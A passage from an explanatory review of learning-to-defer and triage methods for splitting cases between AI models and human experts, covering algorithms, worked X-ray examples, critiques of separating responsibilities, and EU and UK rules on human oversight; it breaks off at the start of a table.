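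De and colleagues therefore proved a weaker property, *α-submodularity*. Handing over a case early brings at least 1 − α times the benefit of handing it over later, when the human already has more cases. This is enough to justify a *greedy algorithm*, which works as follows:

1. Start with every case on the model's side.
2. Try moving each case to the human, refitting the weights each time.
3. Keep the move that lowers the loss most, and repeat until the human has n cases.

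This takes about 41,000 refits for 400 images and 120 human reviews. The algorithm reduces the logarithm of the loss by at least 1/(1 + 1/(1 − α)) of the largest possible reduction. This fraction is a half when α is 0 and a third when α is 0.5.

The proof assumes that the human's expected squared error on each case is below a fixed fraction of the squared correct answer. No human can satisfy this when the correct answer is 0. Some of the eye images in the experiments had a severity score of 0, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them. The algorithm always hands over as many cases as its budget allows. The total counts the penalty λ‖w‖² once for every case the model keeps, so handing over a case can lower the total even if the human does worse on it than the model.

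The method so far divides only the training cases. For a new X-ray, neither the human's error nor the model's is known, so De and colleagues train a separate classifier to predict which of the two should handle it. The simplest version finds the most similar training case and assigns the new X-ray the same way. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, did better on the real data. If new cases resemble the training cases, the human's share of the work should stay about the same.

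### Tests on tweets and eye images

De and colleagues used about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had scored for the severity of hate speech, with three to five scores per tweet. They took the average score as the correct answer and one worker's score, picked at random, as the human's answer. They also used three sets of about 400 eye images, scored for haemorrhage, oedema, or drusen, which appear as yellow spots. Each image had only one expert's score, which they used as the correct answer, so they simulated the human by drawing scores at random. In one setting, the simulated human gave the right score to a healthy eye only 43% of the time on average.

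The greedy algorithm had a lower squared error than four alternatives at most levels of human involvement. One alternative trained the model on all the cases and then handed over the ones with the largest gap between the model's error and the human's. The greedy algorithm's error levelled off once humans took about 30% of the cases. In one pair of images, both with a drusen score of 0, the algorithm kept the clear one and gave the human the one with yellow spots caused by a different disease.

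In another test, the simulated human was almost perfect on a fixed share of the eye images and poor on the rest. The team's error fell as the human took more images, but rose once the human took more than that share. Whoever sets the limit on the human's workload therefore has to choose it well, because the algorithm will give the human as many images as the limit allows. No doctor took part in the eye experiments.

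*Classification Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary and try to keep cases far from it. This problem is also NP-hard. Its objective is how much handing over cases reduces the classifier's loss, minus the human's errors on those cases. The reduction has diminishing returns only approximately, so a modified greedy algorithm gives it less weight in the early steps than in the later ones. The algorithm can also leave part of the budget unused when no remaining case is worth handing over. On three sets of 373 to 705 eye images, the simulated human erred 14% to 20% of the time. Teams in which the human took at most a fifth of the images could outperform both the human and a fully automated classifier, but handing over images did not help when the researchers made the human much less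 accurate.

### Algorithmic triage

A simpler approach keeps the model unchanged and ranks the cases. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, called this *triage* and tested it on diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by high blood sugar. A neural network decided from photographs of the retina which patients needed a specialist. Two smaller networks predicted how likely the main network was to be wrong about each photograph and how likely a doctor was, using disagreement among doctors as the sign of a difficult photograph. The algorithm then handled the photographs on which the doctors' predicted error exceeded its own by the most.

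Giving some photographs to the algorithm frees doctors to spend more time on the rest. If a clinic has enough doctors' time for one reading of each of 1,000 photographs and the algorithm takes 500, doctors can read each of the others twice. The error rate was roughly 5.5% for doctors, 4% for the algorithm and 3.5% with triage. Doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs, and Raghu and colleagues attribute the gain from triage partly to the extra readings.

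They also looked for photographs that a hospital could leave to the algorithm even if it considered a machine's mistake much worse than a doctor's. Ranking by predicted errors produced a group of 44% of the photographs in which the algorithm made no mistakes, compared with 35% when they ranked by the algorithm's own uncertainty. On a second dataset with noisier labels, both groups were smaller and ranking by predicted errors no longer did better. Ranking the original photographs by the true chances of error, which no clinic would know, reduced the team's errors much further. Better predictions of who will be wrong could therefore help more than a slightly better diagnostic model.

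### The best use of two reviews

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that ranking cases by a difference in loss is optimal if the expected losses are known. For any fixed model and any cap on the human's share of cases, the best policy gives a case to the human when

(model's expected loss) − (human's expected loss) > t

where the threshold t is at least 0 and depends on the cap.

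This is because the team's loss equals the loss if the model answered every case, minus the sum of these differences over the human's cases. The first term does not depend on who gets which case, so the best policy gives the human the cases with the largest differences, up to the cap, and skips any with a negative difference. This holds for both squared error and 0-1 loss. Without a cap, t is 0, which gives the learning-to-defer rule.

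Suppose six X-rays arrive and the radiologist has time for two. The table gives the expected squared errors in estimating the width of a shadow.

| X-ray | Model | Radiologist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| B | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| E | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| F | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 91 | 56 | |

She should read B and D, which lowers the total from 91 to 64. Any threshold from 7 up to just under 12 produces this division. Giving her the two X-rays hardest for the model, A and D, would lower the total only to 72, because she finds A nearly as hard as the model does. If she had unlimited time, she would also read A and F, for a total of 53, and the model would still keep C and E.

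The hospital can also use the differences to value her time. A third reading would go to F and lower the total by 7, so the hospital should pay for it only if that improvement is worth more than the reading costs.

The human's expected loss has to account for variation among experts. If the true width is 20 mm and two equally likely radiologists would estimate 15 and 25, the average of their estimates is exactly right, but whichever one gets the X-ray will have a squared error of 25. Okati and colleagues proved that using the experts' average answer in place of their individual answers underestimates the loss. A policy built on the average would send experts too many cases.

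### Training a model for its share of the cases

The theorem covers a fixed model, but Okati and colleagues also trained models for triage. Their algorithm sorts each batch of training cases by the difference between the model's loss and the human's, updates the model only on the cases the model would keep, and sorts again with the updated model. It works with any model trained by gradient descent, whereas the greedy method for ridge regression relies on a formula for the best weights. Sorting requires the correct answer and the human's answer, which are unavailable for new cases, so they train a second network to approximate the final division of cases between human and model.

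One simulation used a regression task with 72 data points and a model too simple to fit all of them. The average squared error was 0.0053 when the model answered everything and 0.0020 when the best policy for that model sent some points to a simulated human. Training the model for its share of the points reduced the error to 0.0009. But pairing this specialised model with the policy designed for the ordinary one raised the error to 0.0031, which is worse than the 0.0020 achieved without specialising. This supports Leitão and colleagues' objection that a specialised model is brittle, since a hospital that changes its assignment rule may also have to retrain the model.

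On 24,783 tweets and 10,000 images of galaxies, the method had the lowest error rate of the five that Okati and colleagues compared, including one based on Mozannar and Sontag's loss. It did best when people could be given up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxy images, so people still labeled many of the items. With no cap, the policy sent almost all the tweets to people. In both datasets, the label counted as correct was the human annotators' most common answer, which probably makes people look more accurate than they are.

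### Several experts, queues and costly answers

With several experts, the system also has to choose whom to ask. In classification, "defer" can be one more label, but regression predicts a number, so there is no finite list of labels to extend. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* points out that the usual scoring method therefore does not carry over to regression. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* instead uses a separate function to pick the model or one of the experts. Suppose the model's expected squared error on an X-ray is 9, a general radiologist's is 4 with a fee of 3, and a specialist's is 2 with a fee of 8. Adding error and fee gives 9, 7 and 10, so the X-ray should go to the general radiologist.

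A fixed limit on deferrals, or a fixed penalty for each one, only roughly describes human capacity when cases arrive unevenly. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly send a post to a reviewer when its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This creates a long queue during a surge, and in a quiet period it leaves reviewers idle while the model makes mistakes they could have caught.

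Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review only when the expected loss from leaving it to the model outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. The expected loss can be larger for a post the model should clearly keep than for a borderline one. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good. Leaving such a post to the model has an expected loss of 0.5, whether the model keeps it or removes it. In a second type, 30% of posts do 10 units of harm and 70% do 10 units of good. The average is clearly positive, so the model should keep these posts, but the expected loss is 3, so a reviewer's time is better spent on them than on the first type.

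*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a language model backed by a queue of experts. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 10 and the model is right 70% of the time at its current confidence level, answering has an expected loss of 3. The system should defer if a review carries a loss of 2, including the delay to later questions, but not if a backlog raises that to 4. The system is not given the 70% in advance and can estimate it only from the questions that experts review. An estimate that is too high can therefore persist, because the system stops deferring the questions that would correct it. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews come in. They assume that the experts are always right, so their rule needs no estimate of human error.

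Training also takes a lot of expert effort, because standard methods need every expert to answer every case, which means 50,000 answers for 10,000 cases and five experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects one expert at random for each case and is more likely to request an answer when the assignment rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. The method gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which keeps the estimate of the loss unbiased. It matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the requests.

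A few designs let both parties influence a case. Raghu and colleagues also added the algorithm's grade to the doctors' grades on the photographs that doctors read, and triage still beat both doctors and the algorithm alone. Their main experiments left this grade out, since a clinic might hide it to avoid biasing the doctors. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the system asks an expert for an answer and then learns how to turn it into the final prediction. In the other designs, one party alone provides the final number or label for each case. In the six-X-ray example, the radiologist reads B and D without seeing the model's estimates, and she never sees A, the X-ray on which she and the model are both least accurate.

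## What separation of responsibilities means and the case against it

Some researchers object to having the radiologist and the model work apart, which even a better deferral policy would not change. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) called learning to defer and its relatives "suboptimal and potentially dangerous" because people may over-trust the machine's decisions and get no help with the cases it defers to them. A year later, Banerjee and colleagues criticised the arrangement, calling it separation of responsibilities. Their alternative is *learning to guide*, in which the machine supplies useful information and a person decides every case.

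### The definition

In the 2024 paper, a policy splits all possible inputs into a set M, which the machine decides, and a set H, which the human decides. For learning to defer, M contains the X-rays with r(x) = 0 and H those with r(x) = 1. The reject option and triage also fit this definition, because it doesn't depend on how the policy makes the split or whether the policy and the classifier are trained together.

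Banerjee and colleagues set three requirements for high-stakes decisions: complementarity over all cases, synergy on the individual case, and reliability. They link reliability, or whether people can trust the team's decisions, to the human oversight that regulators increasingly demand. A split into M and H can achieve complementarity but not synergy, since only one party works on each X-ray. Its reliability depends largely on who, if anyone, checks the decisions in M.

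In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) restated the criticism in terms of responsibility. They write that existing methods make either the human or the AI system responsible for the decision on a given input, which leaves "limited room for direct, joint collaboration on the same instance".

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Learning to guide also makes one party, the human, responsible for every decision, yet the machine contributes to each one. Learning to defer prevents collaboration because the party who decides receives nothing from the other. So a case falls under separation of responsibilities if one party decides it and the other contributes nothing to that decision. The radiologist's past answers may have helped train the policy, but they don't count as a contribution because they include nothing she knows about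 the current patient.

### Borderline cases

The critics list the method in *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) among those that separate responsibilities. But Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) say in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that this method uses the expert's prediction as an additional input, which would make the decision joint. Andrea Passerini co-wrote both descriptions.

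Each description fits part of the paper. In Wilder and colleagues' general formulation, the machine receives a case x and either requests the human's answer h, at a cost c, or does not. If it does, it makes a prediction m(x, h) that may differ from h. The first of their two families of methods learns decisions directly from the features of the case. For this family, they simplify the formula to m(x, h) = h, so the human's answer always stands when the machine requests it. They found that this worked better, and reasoned that the human's answer is often right in the cases where the machine requests it. This version separates responsibilities just as learning to defer does.

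The second family estimates the *value of information*, which is how much the human's answer is expected to improve the prediction. It uses three probability models: one for the label given the case, one for the human's likely answer given the case, and one for the label given both. If the expected improvement exceeds c, the system asks the human and then predicts from the third model.

Suppose a model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.5 for pneumonia, 0.1 for fluid and 0.4 for a healthy lung. The radiologist always recognises a healthy lung, but when something is wrong she is equally likely to call it pneumonia or fluid. On such X-rays, the model alone would be right 50% of the time and the radiologist alone 70%. If she says "fluid", however, pneumonia is still five times as likely as fluid, so the system should answer "pneumonia". A system that answers "healthy" when she does and "pneumonia"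 otherwise would be right 90% of the time. The system and the radiologist would then be deciding jointly on every X-ray that it shows her.

With only two labels, the two families give much the same result. Asking the radiologist is worthwhile only if her answer could change the prediction, so a system that asks her will predict "pneumonia" if she says so and "no pneumonia" if she doesn't. This holds provided that the system's three models agree with each other and she is not so unreliable that the opposite of her answer is the better guess. Wilder and colleagues' two tasks were finding cancer in images of lymph nodes, which had two labels, and classifying galaxies, which had five. The critics are therefore right about the simplified version, and Pugnana and colleagues are right about the value-of-information version when there are more than two labels.

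When a person can override the model, which Punzi and colleagues call human oversight, both contribute to every case, so in principle their responsibilities are not separated. In practice, this depends on the reviewer. If she accepts every output without looking at the image, the model is deciding alone.

A hospital could also defer an X-ray and attach the model's score. The radiologist then decides with the model's help, but the model still decides the cases in M without hers, so responsibilities are separate only for those cases. Madras and colleagues allowed for something like this when they wrote that the first stage of their system could serve "simply as an assistive tool". But the score is useful only if the classifier has not specialised in the cases it keeps at the expense of those it defers.

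| Arrangement | Cases the person does not receive | Cases the person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | Model alone | Person alone |
| Wilder and colleagues, simplified | Model alone | Person alone |
| Wilder and colleagues, value of information | Model alone | Formula using the case and the person's answer |
| Deferral with the score attached | Model alone | Person who sees the score |
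| Person reviews every output | None | Person who sees the output |

Whether a system separates responsibilities can also depend on what counts as a case. Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 system was designed to end that separation. A model first screens each X-ray for 14 possible findings, and the doctor then considers only those the model flags. If the whole X-ray is the case, the doctor decides it with the model's help, but if each possible finding is a case, the model alone decides that the unflagged ones are absent. On the test images, this screening missed an average of 43% of the findings that were present, and the doctor had no chance to restore them.

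### The argument

The critics' papers together make roughly this argument:

1. Existing methods give each case to one party, who decides it alone.
2. The cases that go to the person are the hardest, and the person gets no help with them.
3. People over-trust decisions made by machines.
4. High-stakes decisions need both synergy and human control.

If the critics' claims are all true, high-stakes decisions need a different design. Their claim that one party decides alone is accurate for most of the methods they list, but not for Wilder and colleagues' value-of-information version. Their other claims are more open to dispute.

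### Which cases reach the person

Banerjee and colleagues write that the decisions on which the model abstains are "typically" the hardest. This fits the reject option, but learning to defer hands over the cases where the human is more likely to be right than the model, and these need not be hard for either.

Suppose a hospital receives three kinds of X-ray, on which the model and the radiologist have the following accuracy.

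| Kind of X-ray | Model | Radiologist | Who answers under the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 55% | 50% | Model |
| Unusual anatomy | 60% | 95% | Radiologist |
| Clear and typical | 97% | 99% | Radiologist |

The blurred X-rays stay with the model, even though they are the hardest for both. The radiologist gets the clear ones, although the model would do almost as well on them. If the hospital adds a fee of 0.05 for her time, the clear X-rays go back to the model, and she keeps only the ones that are hard for the model but easy for her.

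If one expert is better at everything, learning to defer would give that expert all the cases, including the easy ones. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that this is not feasible in practice. Leitão and colleagues also criticise learning to defer for this. They think the best fraud analyst on a team should see only the hardest purchases, where others are most likely to make mistakes, and that current methods fail to reserve people's time in this way.

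In Wilder and colleagues' lymph-node study, the machine helped most on the images that were hardest for people, which shows how a model can take over such cases. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the images. A model trained separately from the policy had an error rate of 0.29 on that group. The jointly trained model made no errors there, but it made more errors on another group, which the pathologists read almost perfectly. The dataset had only 127 images, so the result of no errors is based on about 13 of them.

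The critics' claim does hold in some common situations. If the radiologist is equally accurate on every image, or if the hospital has no data on where she errs, the policy can rely only on the model's confidence, and she gets the images the model is least confident about. Leitão and colleagues describe fraud detection as working this way.

Separation causes a different problem with the blurred X-rays. Neither the AI nor the radiologist can read them reliably, but a radiologist who saw one could ask for a new scan. Under the optimal rule she never sees them, because the rule assigns each X-ray based only on who is more likely to label it correctly.

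### Help changes the person's answers

In the standard mathematics of deferral, the person gets no help from the machine. Pugnana and colleagues describe the expert in learning to defer as a fixed predictor. Punzi and colleagues' general model of the human takes only the case and the human's own expertise as inputs, not the machine's output. The training data therefore record what the radiologist said when she read the X-rays by herself.

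A hospital could easily show her the model's output with each deferred X-ray, but this would change her answers and make the policy's estimate of her accuracy out of date.

In the earlier example with two kinds of X-ray, the classifier handled the first kind with 95% accuracy and the radiologist read the second with 85% accuracy, for 90% overall. Suppose she now sees the classifier's output on the second kind. If this raises her accuracy there to 90%, overall accuracy rises to 92.5%. If she instead follows the classifier too often when it is wrong and her accuracy there drops to 75%, overall accuracy falls to 85%, the same as if she had read every X-ray unaided.

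Advice could also change which X-rays she should read. If she would be 97% accurate on the first kind after seeing the classifier's output, the most accurate policy would send her those as well. Deferral would then have become assistance, because the classifier would no longer decide any cases by itself, and she would have twice as many X-rays to read.

To find out which of these would happen, the hospital has to collect new answers from her with the model's output on the screen. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests that guarantees for this kind of collaboration require data on how often each combination of the parties' predictions and the true outcome occurs. Her old answers do not provide this data because she gave them without seeing the model's advice. The hospital may also have to collect answers again when it changes the model, since different advice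 could change her answers. Deferral can therefore be combined with helping the person, but the estimates behind the deferral policy then take more work to obtain.

### Over-trust and missing oversight

The claim about over-trust fits poorly with the claim that one party decides alone. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stick to a first suggestion, and *automation bias* is the tendency to over-trust a suggestion from a machine. Both require a person to see the suggestion. Under strict separation, the radiologist never sees the model's answers on the X-rays in M, and the model gives none on those in H, so she has no suggestion to anchor on or over-trust.

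Over-trust is a much more natural worry when a person reviews the machine's output or receives its score with a deferred case. The critics may have such a reviewer in mind, since they say that over-reliance leads to a loss of human oversight. For example, a radiologist whose hospital asks her to sign off on everything in M might stop looking at the images after a few hundred correct answers. That would be a failure of oversight, but the definition of separation of responsibilities excludes oversight.

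How often a reviewer agrees with the machine is also a poor measure of over-trust. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) notes that a high rate of reliance can reflect either appropriate use of accurate advice or too much faith in wrong advice. Suppose a model is right on 760 of 800 X-rays and the radiologist accepts 760 of its answers, a 95% rate of agreement. She may have accepted exactly the correct answers, or she may have accepted all 40 wrong ones and rejected 40 correct ones.

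The more serious concern about strict separation is that nobody checks M. If the model decides those 800 X-rays alone, its 40 errors go straight into patients' records. A hospital could have a radiologist reread a random 5% of them, and she would come across about two of the errors. This might reveal a sharp rise in the error rate, but it would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

The error rate may well rise. Leitão and colleagues note that learning to defer does not account for changes in the data, such as fraudsters changing their tactics in response to the detection system. It also can't simply learn from new cases as they arrive, because those in M have no human answer. Purchases that were rightly left to the model last year may need a human decision now, but the people best able to notice this never see them. In this case, the managers who keep the policy running would be the ones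 whose trust is misplaced.

### Synergy and control are separate demands

The critics ask for both synergy and human control, but these need separate arguments because a design can have either without the other. When a formula averages the radiologist's 0.2 with the model's 0.7, both contribute to the result but neither makes the final decision. When the radiologist reads an X-ray alone, she has complete control but there is no synergy.

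The case for synergy rests on accuracy, so its strength depends on how much accuracy delegation loses in a given setting.

Human control may be worth having even when it does not make decisions more accurate. Patients may want a doctor to decide, or want someone who can listen to an objection. But control can also make decisions less accurate and add work. In the example with two kinds of X-ray, having the radiologist decide everything unaided would lower accuracy from 90% to 85% and double the number of X-rays she reads. A hospital that insists on her control would need guidance good enough to make up the five percentage points. In fraud detection and credit scoring, Leitão and colleagues consider it impractical or even uneconomic to rely on people for every decision. The critics limit their argument to high-stakes decisions, which avoids some of this problem but does not settle which decisions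 count as high-stakes. A bank may regard a single purchase as routine even though a wrongly blocked payment could matter a great deal to the customer.

Giving a person the final word also doesn't guarantee that they are in control. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse guidance to steer people towards decisions that serve an undisclosed third party. They expect the decision maker's expertise, and the requirement that guidance be understandable, to help prevent this.

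### Deciding and being accountable

"Responsibility" has two meanings in this debate. In the definition, the responsible party is the one whose answer becomes the decision, while in law and ethics it is the one held accountable if that decision is wrong. A model can be responsible only in the first sense. Assigning an X-ray to the model instead of a human changes who decides, but people and organisations remain accountable for the result. If the model misses a pneumonia, the patient will complain to the hospital or to the company that sold the software.

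*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates responsibility into four stages. Those behind a prediction answer for its accuracy and fairness, and those behind a recommendation answer for the reasons supporting it. At the decision stage, the questions are whether whoever adopted the recommendation used judgement or accepted it by reflex, and whether they could really have overridden it. Those who carry out the decision answer for whether they had permission and can undo it.

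These stages can merge. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice treated a German credit-scoring agency's score as the decision because the lender had adopted it without further consideration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws the ethical conclusion that when someone adopts a recommendation without judgement, whoever is answerable for the recommendation is also answerable for the decision.

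Under learning to guide, the human always gives the final answer, but responsibility may still shift. A radiologist who turns the machine's text into a diagnosis without looking at the image has decided only in form, and legal and ethical responsibility may move to those who supplied the text. This is a problem for the critics' claim, made by Banerjee and colleagues in 2023, that responsibilities cannot shift because the human makes every decision by construction.

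### What European law requires

Since 2018, *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender that lets a model decide some loan applications alone makes such a decision for every application in M, however many others it sends to its staff.

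Separation is still allowed under three exceptions, which the Irish regulator lists in its guidance *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* (dataprotection.ie): the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention, so an applicant may be able to have a case moved from M to H after the model has decided it. *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital-rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among EU member states no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22.

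In the United Kingdom, *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making* has replaced Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A clerk confirming every output without reading it would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions,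 so it too links over-trust more to assistance than to delegation.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide or confirm every case. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. A hospital could probably let a model decide some X-rays alone if staff monitored it and could reverse its answers. A set M that no member of staff could inspect or change would be much harder to reconcile with the article.

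As of December 2026, these rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. The later date covers medical devices, according to the law firm Cobalt, so it probably covers X-ray software too. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect for them will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

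It is unclear whether such rules protect anyone. Banerjee and colleagues cite Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which criticises laws that depend on a person supervising the machine. Such doubts weaken the case for human control as well as the case for leaving decisions to a model. If people are poor at spotting a machine's mistakes, an overseer adds little safety, and a person who decides every case with a machine's guidance may not add much more.

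The effect of an oversight requirement depends largely on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a radiologist has a button for overriding the model. To learn whether she presses it when the model is wrong, someone has to give her X-rays that the model is known to have misread and count how many of the errors she catches.

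## What is lost when only one party answers

Delegation can halve a team's accuracy or leave it unchanged, depending on what each party knows and what the expert can report.

### Two facts and four diagnoses

Pugnana and colleagues constructed an example in which the loss is severe. Two independent facts about a patient, each equally likely to be "no" or "yes", together determine which of four diagnoses is correct. The model sees the first fact, such as a pattern in the vital signs. The expert learns the second by asking about the patient's medical history.

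| | Second fact: no | Second fact: yes |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: no | A | B |
| First fact: yes | C | D |

The model is given the row and the expert is given the column. If the first fact is "no", the model can rule out C and D but has to guess between A and B, so it is right half the time. The expert can rule out one column and is also right half the time. A deferral policy uses only the information the model has. In either row it chooses between two parties who are each right half the time, so every such policy has an accuracy of 1/2.

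An oracle that knew in advance which party would be right could raise accuracy from 1/2 to 3/4, and no other way of choosing between them could do better. If both parties guess at random, both are wrong for 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of patients. A predictor that receives both parties' facts is right even for these patients, because the two facts together determine the diagnosis.

Pugnana and colleagues also simulated 4,000 cases with noisy measurements in place of the two facts. They tested three versions, varying how informative each measurement was, and in all three the oracle did worse than a model that used both measurements.

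*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) computes the same kind of ceiling, the accuracy of perfect routing between people and AI, on 122 low-confidence test items. Such ceilings are easy to overinterpret because they count lucky guesses. If two parties answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, perfect routing between them would still be 75% accurate. The study's actual gains from bringing people in were only 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on the three datasets where they were concentrated.

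The ceiling of 1/2 also depends on the expert guessing at random. Suppose she habitually assumes that the first fact is "no". She then answers A or B and is right about every patient in the top row. The policy's input includes the row, so it can send her the top row and keep the bottom one, for an accuracy of 3/4. She could do equally well without the habit if she knew that the policy sent her only patients from the top row, because she could then infer the first fact from being sent a patient. The standard theory leaves out this inference because it treats the expert as a fixed predictor.

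Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, studied this effect with the roles reversed, so that a person decides when to hand a task to a machine. In one example, a buyer using a shopping agent should pay at most €100 for an item, plus €20 if she needs it urgently and another €20 if market prices are rising. Each condition holds half the time. The buyer knows only whether the purchase is urgent, and the agent has only the market data. Either of them alone would add €10 for the unknown fact and always be €10 off, a squared error of 100. If the designer instead builds the agent to treat every purchase as urgent, the buyer will hand over only her urgent purchases, which the agent prices exactly. She still prices the other half herself, so the average squared error falls to 50.

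Working alone, the redesigned agent would do worse than the ordinary one, with an average squared error of 200. Greenwood and colleagues proved that the best machine for this kind of team can be an arbitrarily better teammate than the best stand-alone machine, though finding it is NP-hard in general. In their account, delegation is the only option when the parties cannot communicate before each decision or when communicating would take too long. When they can communicate in time, an agent that also learned how urgent the purchase was would have no error.

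### Why the best combination is never worse

A deferral system outputs the expert's answer h on the X-rays it sends to her and the model's answer on the others. Its output is therefore a function of the case x and, for some cases, h, so the best of all such functions must do at least as well as the best deferral rule. This is true even for a system that asks her about exactly the same X-rays, as long as it can answer something other than h.

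The four diagnoses show how much this freedom can help. Suppose the first fact is "no" and the expert says C. Her answer must be wrong, because C is in the bottom row. But she says C only when the second fact is "no", so the correct diagnosis is A. A predictor that accounts for how she reasons diagnoses every patient correctly, even though she gives only a label and half her labels are wrong.

*Defer-and-Fusion* (Charusaie, Jafari Fesharaki and Samadi, 2024) reports that a predictor that uses the human's decision strictly improves on learning to defer, both in theory and experiments. This cannot hold for every task, because the advantage usually disappears when there are only two labels, as it does for Wilder and colleagues' value-of-information method.

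Suppose the radiologist can say only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". For any given X-ray, a rule must set the system's response to each answer, so there are four possible rules: always answer "pneumonia", always answer "no pneumonia", repeat what she said, or say the opposite. The first two ignore her, and the better of them is the model's own answer. The system can therefore follow her, ignore her or reverse her answer, and deferral already allows it to follow or ignore her.

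Reversing her answer is right with probability 1 − a, where a is her accuracy on such images, so it beats the model's answer only if 1 − a is greater than the model's confidence. If the confidence is 0.7, she would have to be right on fewer than 30% of these images, far worse than chance. Unless the expert is wrong that often, the best combination of a model and a yes-or-no answer is no more accurate than the best deferral policy.

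The gap closes because the label carries so little information. In the earlier example with two independent clues, the radiologist put the chance of pneumonia at 0.31 after learning of the symptom, and combining this with the model's evidence raised it to 0.64. If she could give only a label, she would say "no pneumonia" whether or not the patient had the symptom, so no rule could recover the clue from her answer.

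### Three labels

With three labels, letting only one party answer can lose accuracy even when the expert gives just a label and her mistakes have no pattern. Suppose the model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.45 for pneumonia, 0.45 for fluid and 0.10 for a collapsed lung. The radiologist is right 60% of the time whatever the true condition, and her errors are split evenly between the other two labels. Ignoring her gives an accuracy of 0.45, and deferring to her gives 0.60.

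| Radiologist's answer | How often she gives it | Chance that she is right | Best answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 38% | 71% | Pneumonia | 71% |
| Fluid | 38% | 71% | Fluid | 71% |
| Collapsed lung | 24% | 25% | Pneumonia or fluid | 37.5% |

When she says "collapsed lung", she is probably wrong, because the condition is so unlikely. The best combination overrides her on these X-rays and follows her on the rest, which gives an accuracy of 0.63.

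More generally, suppose there are K labels, she is right with probability a, and her errors are spread evenly. The system should override her when the model gives its top label more than a(K − 1)/(1 − a) times the probability of the label she chose. With a at 0.6 and three labels, this threshold is 3, and in the example the model rates pneumonia 4.5 times as likely as a collapsed lung. With two labels the threshold is 1.5, so the system overrides her only if the model's top label has a probability above 0.6. In that case the model is more accurate than she is, and a deferral policy would have left the decision to the model. If she were right 90% of the time, the threshold with three labels would be 18 and the system would follow her on all these X-rays. Combining the two answers therefore adds little when the expert is rarely wrong, unless her mistakes follow a pattern that the model can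 detect.

An expert who is less accurate than the model can also be worth asking. If the model's probabilities are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, a deferral policy leaves the X-ray with the model, for an accuracy of 0.65. Asking the same radiologist and combining the answers raises this to 0.67, because if she says "fluid", fluid becomes the most likely condition. Whether two percentage points justify another reading depends on its cost.

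### Someone has to find the best combination

The argument so far holds for the best function of x and h, which a hospital does not know in advance, but not for an arbitrary one. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* proves this for two labels and parties who give calibrated probabilities. Any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into an answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

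Twenty X-rays are enough to show how this can happen.

| Number of X-rays | Model's probability of pneumonia | Radiologist's probability | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
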